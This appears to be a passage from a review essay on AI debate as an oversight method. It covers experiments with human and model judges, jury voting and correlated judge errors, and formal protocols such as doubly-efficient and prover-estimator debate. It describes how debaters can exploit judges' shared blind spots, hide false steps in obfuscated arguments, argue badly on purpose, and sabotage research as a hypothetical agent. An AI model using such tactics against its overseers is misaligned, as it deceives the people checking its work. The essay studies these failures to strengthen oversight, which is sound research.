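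The choice of problems also affected the results. In an earlier experiment with different programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when it saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues blamed the answer key. One task asked for all the dates in a range, including the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and all three were marked wrong. The researchers found possible faults in 57% of the tasks and left the set out of their main comparison. That was reasonable, but it is a little uncomfortable that they examined the answer key so closely after a bad result for debate.

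### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

Judges in the code experiments could in principle check everything from the text they were given. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues studied judges who could not look up the facts they had to decide about and often started with a false belief. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic airliners. Someone who believes that no supersonic airliner ever existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again.

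The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92. This is good evidence that the debate moved people toward the correct answers, but weaker evidence that they ended up reliable, because 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

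The model judges reacted very differently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that most of the models already knew the relevant facts, so a debate could add little and might confuse them.

To imitate mistaken people, Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief. Before the debate, these judges nearly always chose the false statement. After it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may only be following instructions. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that no experts verified their statements.

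### Juries that make the same mistakes

A mistaken belief is one kind of systematic error, which is more dangerous in a debate than a random error because a debater can exploit it. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that even evenly matched debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots, which is the general form of judge hacking. A word limit or a quotation checker can stop one trick, but the debaters may find another. For example, the critics trained by Wells and colleagues attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, which worked on both judges tested, though more slowly on the stronger one.

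Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. But if a debater finds an argument that leaves each juror only 40% likely to be right, the majority is right just 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A jury therefore reduces the errors that jurors make separately, but makes the result worse when the same argument misleads most of them.

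Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes. Among people, a simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, compared with 65.3% for votes weighted by confidence. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individual judges in roughly the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading one. Weighting by confidence makes sense because people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right more often, about 74% of the time. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy.

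Adding model judges did little to improve accuracy. Weighted votes were right 55% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 62% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given most members of some panels the same false belief, and enlarging such a panel still left a mistaken majority.

Discussion between copies of one model mainly produced conformity. In three-judge panels, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed theirs. Judges who were alone in being right also gave in more often than judges who were alone in being wrong. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models more, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. However, the researchers also gave those judges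 different personas and did not test voting in such panels, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges, a common estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between judges, which makes nine model judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product descriptions, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Mixing families helps somewhat, but 21 judges were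 still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

Neither study involved debates, and a debater looking for shared weaknesses could make the correlation worse. The same concern applies to a single judge and its critic. In the experiments on code and puzzles, the judge and critic always came from the same developer, and *When does debate help a weak judge* mentions that this may give them the same blind spots.

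*RoPoLL* shows that when a panel of judge models averages its members' scores, one corrupted judge can distort the result without limit. It proposes a more robust average that tolerates bad scores from up to half the panel. This would help against a trick that works on one model, but not against one that works on most of them.

People may have more varied weaknesses than models, which is a reason to keep them on the jury. But three to ten minutes of discussion between strangers recruited online is a weak test of a jury, and so is a debate between models that nobody has trained to exploit one. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, still lists confidence weighting, pooled judgments and discussion as open questions. Carro and colleagues say their debates test average arguments, whereas a jury needs to withstand the worst ones a debater can find.

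### How much a judge needs to be able to check

All of these safeguards depend on a judge that can check at least some of what it hears, but a judge that could check everything would not need the debate. Elasky and colleagues showed this by replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a copy of the debater. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debates, so the benefit of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the benefit was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

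A judge can also be too weak for debate to help. Carro and colleagues cite earlier Google DeepMind work in which debate helped little, or even did harm, when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is intermediate. Their human judges don't fully fit this pattern, since they presumably knew much less about the topics than the debaters did and still benefited, but people and small models are weak in different ways.

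Debate is useful because checking a claim is often much easier than thinking of it. To catch the program that printed 4, the judge only had to run it once with the input 0, which the critic had suggested. Similarly, a judge who would never have guessed that the café owner had an email can easily read it.

This suggests giving judges tools, such as the ability to run code or search for a document. The judges in the experiments on code traced programs by hand, and some of their worst mistakes were about what a program would do, which they could have checked immediately by running it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for shortcuts in solutions to scientific problems, also concludes that judges need tools and web access, because they miss shortcuts in problems that are too hard for them.

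But the same study shows that checking individual claims is not always enough. A model can find a number by repeatedly narrowing a range instead of doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step is correct, so a judge that checks each one finds no error. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to look for shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

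A tool also can't make up for a critic that misses the flaw. If nobody mentions the input 0, a judge that can run the program still has to think of trying it. With a short program, the judge could try thousands of inputs, but then it is using the tool to search for the flaw itself, which is the critic's job. For a plan to study a new drug, there may be nothing to run, and the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to tell a serious objection from an irrelevant one. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list this kind of verification, which is limited by the supervisor's expertise, among the five main bottlenecks in human supervision.

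Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge before relying on them, to see whether the critic is the better classifier and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The test takes little effort and would have shown that the gpt-oss judge did not check them. But it requires questions with known answers, which will usually be easier than the questions a supervisor needs debate for. A judge that checks carefully on the easier questions may still repeat the critic when it cannot follow the argument.

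## Debate protocols with mathematical proofs and what they ask of the honest side

Tests on easy questions can't establish how a debate will go on hard ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that a debate's rules favour the truth, and have succeeded for several sets of rules, or protocols. But the proofs assume that the honest debater plays a particular strategy, so they don't apply when that debater argues badly.

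### What the proofs guarantee

Suppose that Alice, an AI system, answers a question and Bob, another AI system, disputes her answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define two properties that a protocol should have. Completeness covers the cases where Alice is right. It means that she has a strategy that wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness covers the cases where she is wrong, and means that Bob has a strategy that keeps her chance of winning to at most *s*, whatever she does. If *W*(*A*, *B*) is Alice's chance of winning, the two properties are:

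Alice is right: ∃*A* ∀*B* *W*(*A*, *B*) ≥ *c*

Alice is wrong: ∃*B* ∀*A* *W*(*A*, *B*) ≤ *s*

Here *c* is more than one half and *s* is less. In both cases the honest side can win more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The café owner could also have won by showing the judge the email, whichever lawyer the joiner hired. Her trial was complete in roughly this sense, but she lost without showing it. Completeness means only that the honest debater has a winning strategy, so one who uses a different strategy may lose, even to a weak opponent.

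### A judge who checks one step

The proof in the 2018 debate proposal relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted an honest debater to need little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge to need far less. They call this doubly-efficient debate. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
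3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If the problem takes *T* steps to solve, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however large *T* is. This is an extreme form of party presentation, since the judge looks at a step only if Bob disputes it.

In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. The agreed plan is to include only studies that lasted at least six weeks, and to answer yes if more than half of them found a benefit. Alice lists five studies, three of which found a benefit, and answers yes. But one of those three lasted only four weeks. Without it, two of the four remaining studies found a benefit, so the correct answer is no.

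If Bob disputes the inclusion of that study, the judge looks up how long it lasted and Alice loses. If he disputes a different study, the judge finds that Alice was right to include it, and she wins the debate with a false answer. If Bob overlooks the short study 10% of the time, he loses 10% of the debates he should win. A better judge would not change that, because the judge already rules correctly on whichever study Bob disputes.

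After training, the developer runs the debate without a human judge and trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The developer therefore can't tell an answer with no flaws from one whose flaws Bob missed.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, uses Robert Moses to illustrate how skilled Bob may have to be. Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not notice. To supervise an AI system that drafts laws, a debate would need an equally competent anti-Moses.

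Alice has to be careful too, even when her answer is right, because she loses if Bob finds any false step, including one that doesn't affect her answer. If she gets each step right 99.9% of the time and her errors are independent, she has only a 37% chance of writing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The student debater in New York lost in much the same way after saying that some emeralds were on the wrong planet.

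People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which Alice predicts what share of people would accept the step. Suppose she predicts that three-quarters of people would call a study flawed, and Bob objects. The judge then polls people and checks whether the share is close enough to three-quarters. In this version the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%.

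The poll doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but its size depends on *K*, which measures how strongly errors in the predictions affect the final answer. With the published protocol's constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements even when *K* is 1. The researchers seem to have chosen constants that suit the proof, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgements.

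### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow, and spelling them out could take far too long. Alice could instead write only the main steps and expand the one that Bob disputes. If an argument has 1,000 main steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob would have to choose a main step before Alice expands it, and he may not be able to tell which one is wrong.

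Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this in debates between people. The technique, which they call an obfuscated argument, is a long argument for a false conclusion with only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the wrong steps.

Their simplest example is a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims it is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to be sure of picking a false one. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could work out which half Alice had miscounted. Here he has to guess, and if Alice keeps splitting the range, he will almost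 always end up at a small range that contains no factor.

Bob could offer his own proof that the number isn't prime. Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake but that she can't locate it, which is what Bob says about hers. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They worried more about their physics debates, which covered icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater seemed able to build a false argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one.

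Alice can construct an argument with a hidden flaw by picking a relevant-sounding claim that supports her answer and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. She doesn't need to know which of her claims are false, so questioning her won't reveal the flaw.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long. In two examples, about 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument. The largest disagreement about the probability of any final claim was between nearly 100% and 96%. Small differences like this matter in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims that are each 98% likely to be true, it is only 55% likely to be true, but a judge who can't tell 98% from 100% couldn't distinguish that argument from a sound one.

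Bob may be as capable as Alice, know everything she knows, and still lose, because hiding a flaw can be much easier than finding it. The critic had the easier job in Google DeepMind's training, but its job becomes the harder one when the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore either be not too long or have a conclusion that stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

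### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability but doesn't have to say which one is wrong. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, and the debate continues until a human judge decides the last one. In the earlier rounds, Bob's new probabilities settle Alice's bets on his old ones, so inconsistency counts against him.

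Suppose Alice has made an obfuscated argument from ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 90% and still rate the conclusion as certainly false, because he may also say how the probabilities are connected. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for a subclaim, and the judge then decides it, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains

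0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by betting that 90% is too high. She can profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. To rule this out, the proof lets Bob use Alice's abilities as part of his strategy. This is reasonable if the two are copies of one model, but the theorem doesn't cover a Bob who is much weaker than Alice and has no access to her abilities.

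Because Bob is allowed to spread his doubts, he can also cheat. Suppose Alice has a correct argument that depends on all of its 100 steps. A dishonest Bob could give each step a 99% probability of being correct and rate the conclusion as false. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice could gain only 0.01 by correcting him on any one step.

Completeness therefore holds only if Alice's argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Suppose Alice argues that most of a field's 90 papers support a method, because 60 of them do. Fifteen of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For the argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100.

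An honest Alice whose only argument is fragile may lose, even if she is right and knows it. In legal terms, she bears the burden of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as a safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish a correct fragile argument from a false one. They also think people should distrust fragile arguments that depend on imprecise human judgements. This defence is persuasive for questions about evidence but less so for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin an otherwise correct proof. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

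The theorem guarantees less to an honest Bob than doubly-efficient debate does. It shows that for every Alice there is a Bob who does well against her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his work also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

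The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It shows that lying doesn't benefit Alice in the long run, which is useful for training, but she may still win a particular debate dishonestly. In a revised version from July 2026, the researchers report that the theorem needed correcting because an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong.

### Choosing what to check at random

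*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for the same class of problems that requires much less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A human judge decides the last subclaim.

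The test for fragility uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the stability number ρ. This quantity also determines the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim. In the 90-paper example, if Alice's claim of a majority is false, at least 15 of the 60 papers she relies on must fail to support it. Bob picks one of the 60 at random, so he has at least a 25% chance of choosing a false subclaim. If Alice relied on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under a limit of ρ = 4, Alice would lose with that argument before anyone checked a paper.

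With *d* rounds of splitting, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the minimum is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times raises the chance of catching the false answer at least once to about 99%. With 90 subclaims in each round, an exhaustive search would have to check 729,000 final subclaims.

Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is false. He only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, calculate the probabilities and choose at random. In the caffeine example, if the limit allowed an argument that fragile, Bob would pick the four-week study one time in three, even if he would never have noticed it himself. This protocol protects the verdict from Bob's oversights better than any of the earlier ones do.

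Li and colleagues prove that honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average.

The protocol is still demanding for Alice, because the proof assumes that an honest Alice can find a robust argument and answer every subclaim correctly. Suppose the judge checks the chosen paper directly, and a supervisor repeats the debate 20 times and rejects Alice's answer if she loses once. A false claim of a majority then survives at most 0.3% of the time. But if Alice is right about the majority and has misread just one of the 60 papers, the supervisor rejects her answer 29% of the time. It might be better for the supervisor to count how often she loses, since she loses at least 25% of debates when the majority claim is false but under 2% when she has only made the harmless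 mistake.

The proof also assumes that all participants start with the same question and material, and agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument, but must answer the last subclaim correctly. The proof therefore treats human judgement as a black box that gives the right answer to any question simple enough to reach it. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of subclaim, the verdict will be wrong too. If the café owner's email is not in the shared material and no subclaim concerns it, choosing subclaims at random will never reveal it.

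Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. To check an argument reliably, the judge and an honest Bob need a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^*d*, even if they can see the entire argument. Checking fragile arguments therefore still takes many human judgements unless researchers can exploit some regularity in how people judge.

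Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the opposing debater. One of its methods works when the final answer would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. Having no opponent removes the risk of a weak one, but someone still has to present the correct answer competently.

### Getting models to learn the honest strategy

A developer needs models that have actually learned to play the debate game well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what the developer would have to show. A safety case explains step by step, with evidence, why a developer thinks a system can be used safely in a particular setting. The paper's case concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research for a company in an isolated data centre and might sabotage the work.

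They divide the claim that training has taught the debaters to play well into three parts:

- Models of a realistic size can play strategies close to the best ones. A mathematical proof would support this.
- Training has settled, so neither debater is still improving. The developer can check whether rewards have levelled off.
- The debaters have settled close to the best possible play, instead of getting stuck at something worse. There is little evidence for this so far.

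The last part is the hardest to establish. Suppose Bob has never tried checking how long a study lasted. Alice then has no reason to leave out short studies, and both debaters could stop improving while she still wins with false answers. A model might also argue badly on purpose. Buhl and colleagues would therefore require evidence that the debaters haven't missed much better strategies, and they call the lack of a reliable way to get this evidence a major gap. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob. If her rewards stay about the same, he probably wasn't missing many good replies.

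The theorem for prover-estimator debate can require the debaters to play almost perfectly. Suppose a developer wants Alice to be right more than 95% of the time, in debates with three rounds of splitting and a stability of 4. The theorem then requires each debater to be within about 0.00004 points of its best possible result, on a scale where a bet in the last round is worth at most one point. On all but about 0.004% of questions, Alice must also have a stable argument that she can fully defend. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so real training could succeed without meeting them, but the developer could not then rely on the theorem.

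Learning to debate well may also not be enough, because an honest debater may know something it can't defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, the sense people develop, after seeing many projects, of which ones are promising. Their argument also requires human judges without serious systematic errors, since random mistakes should average out during training but shared biases will not. They leave the evidence for stability blank because they don't yet know how to support that claim.

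Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows some debates to reach the wrong answer, but it applies only where a few wrong answers can't do serious harm and the developer keeps training the system while using it. For the agent's final research paper, they propose holding several debates and using the paper only if it passes all of them. If Bob missed a flaw 10% of the time and his mistakes were independent, he would miss it in all three of three debates only once in a thousand. But if he misses it because the model never looks for it, more debates won't help. They conclude that developers can't yet make a strong safety case this way.
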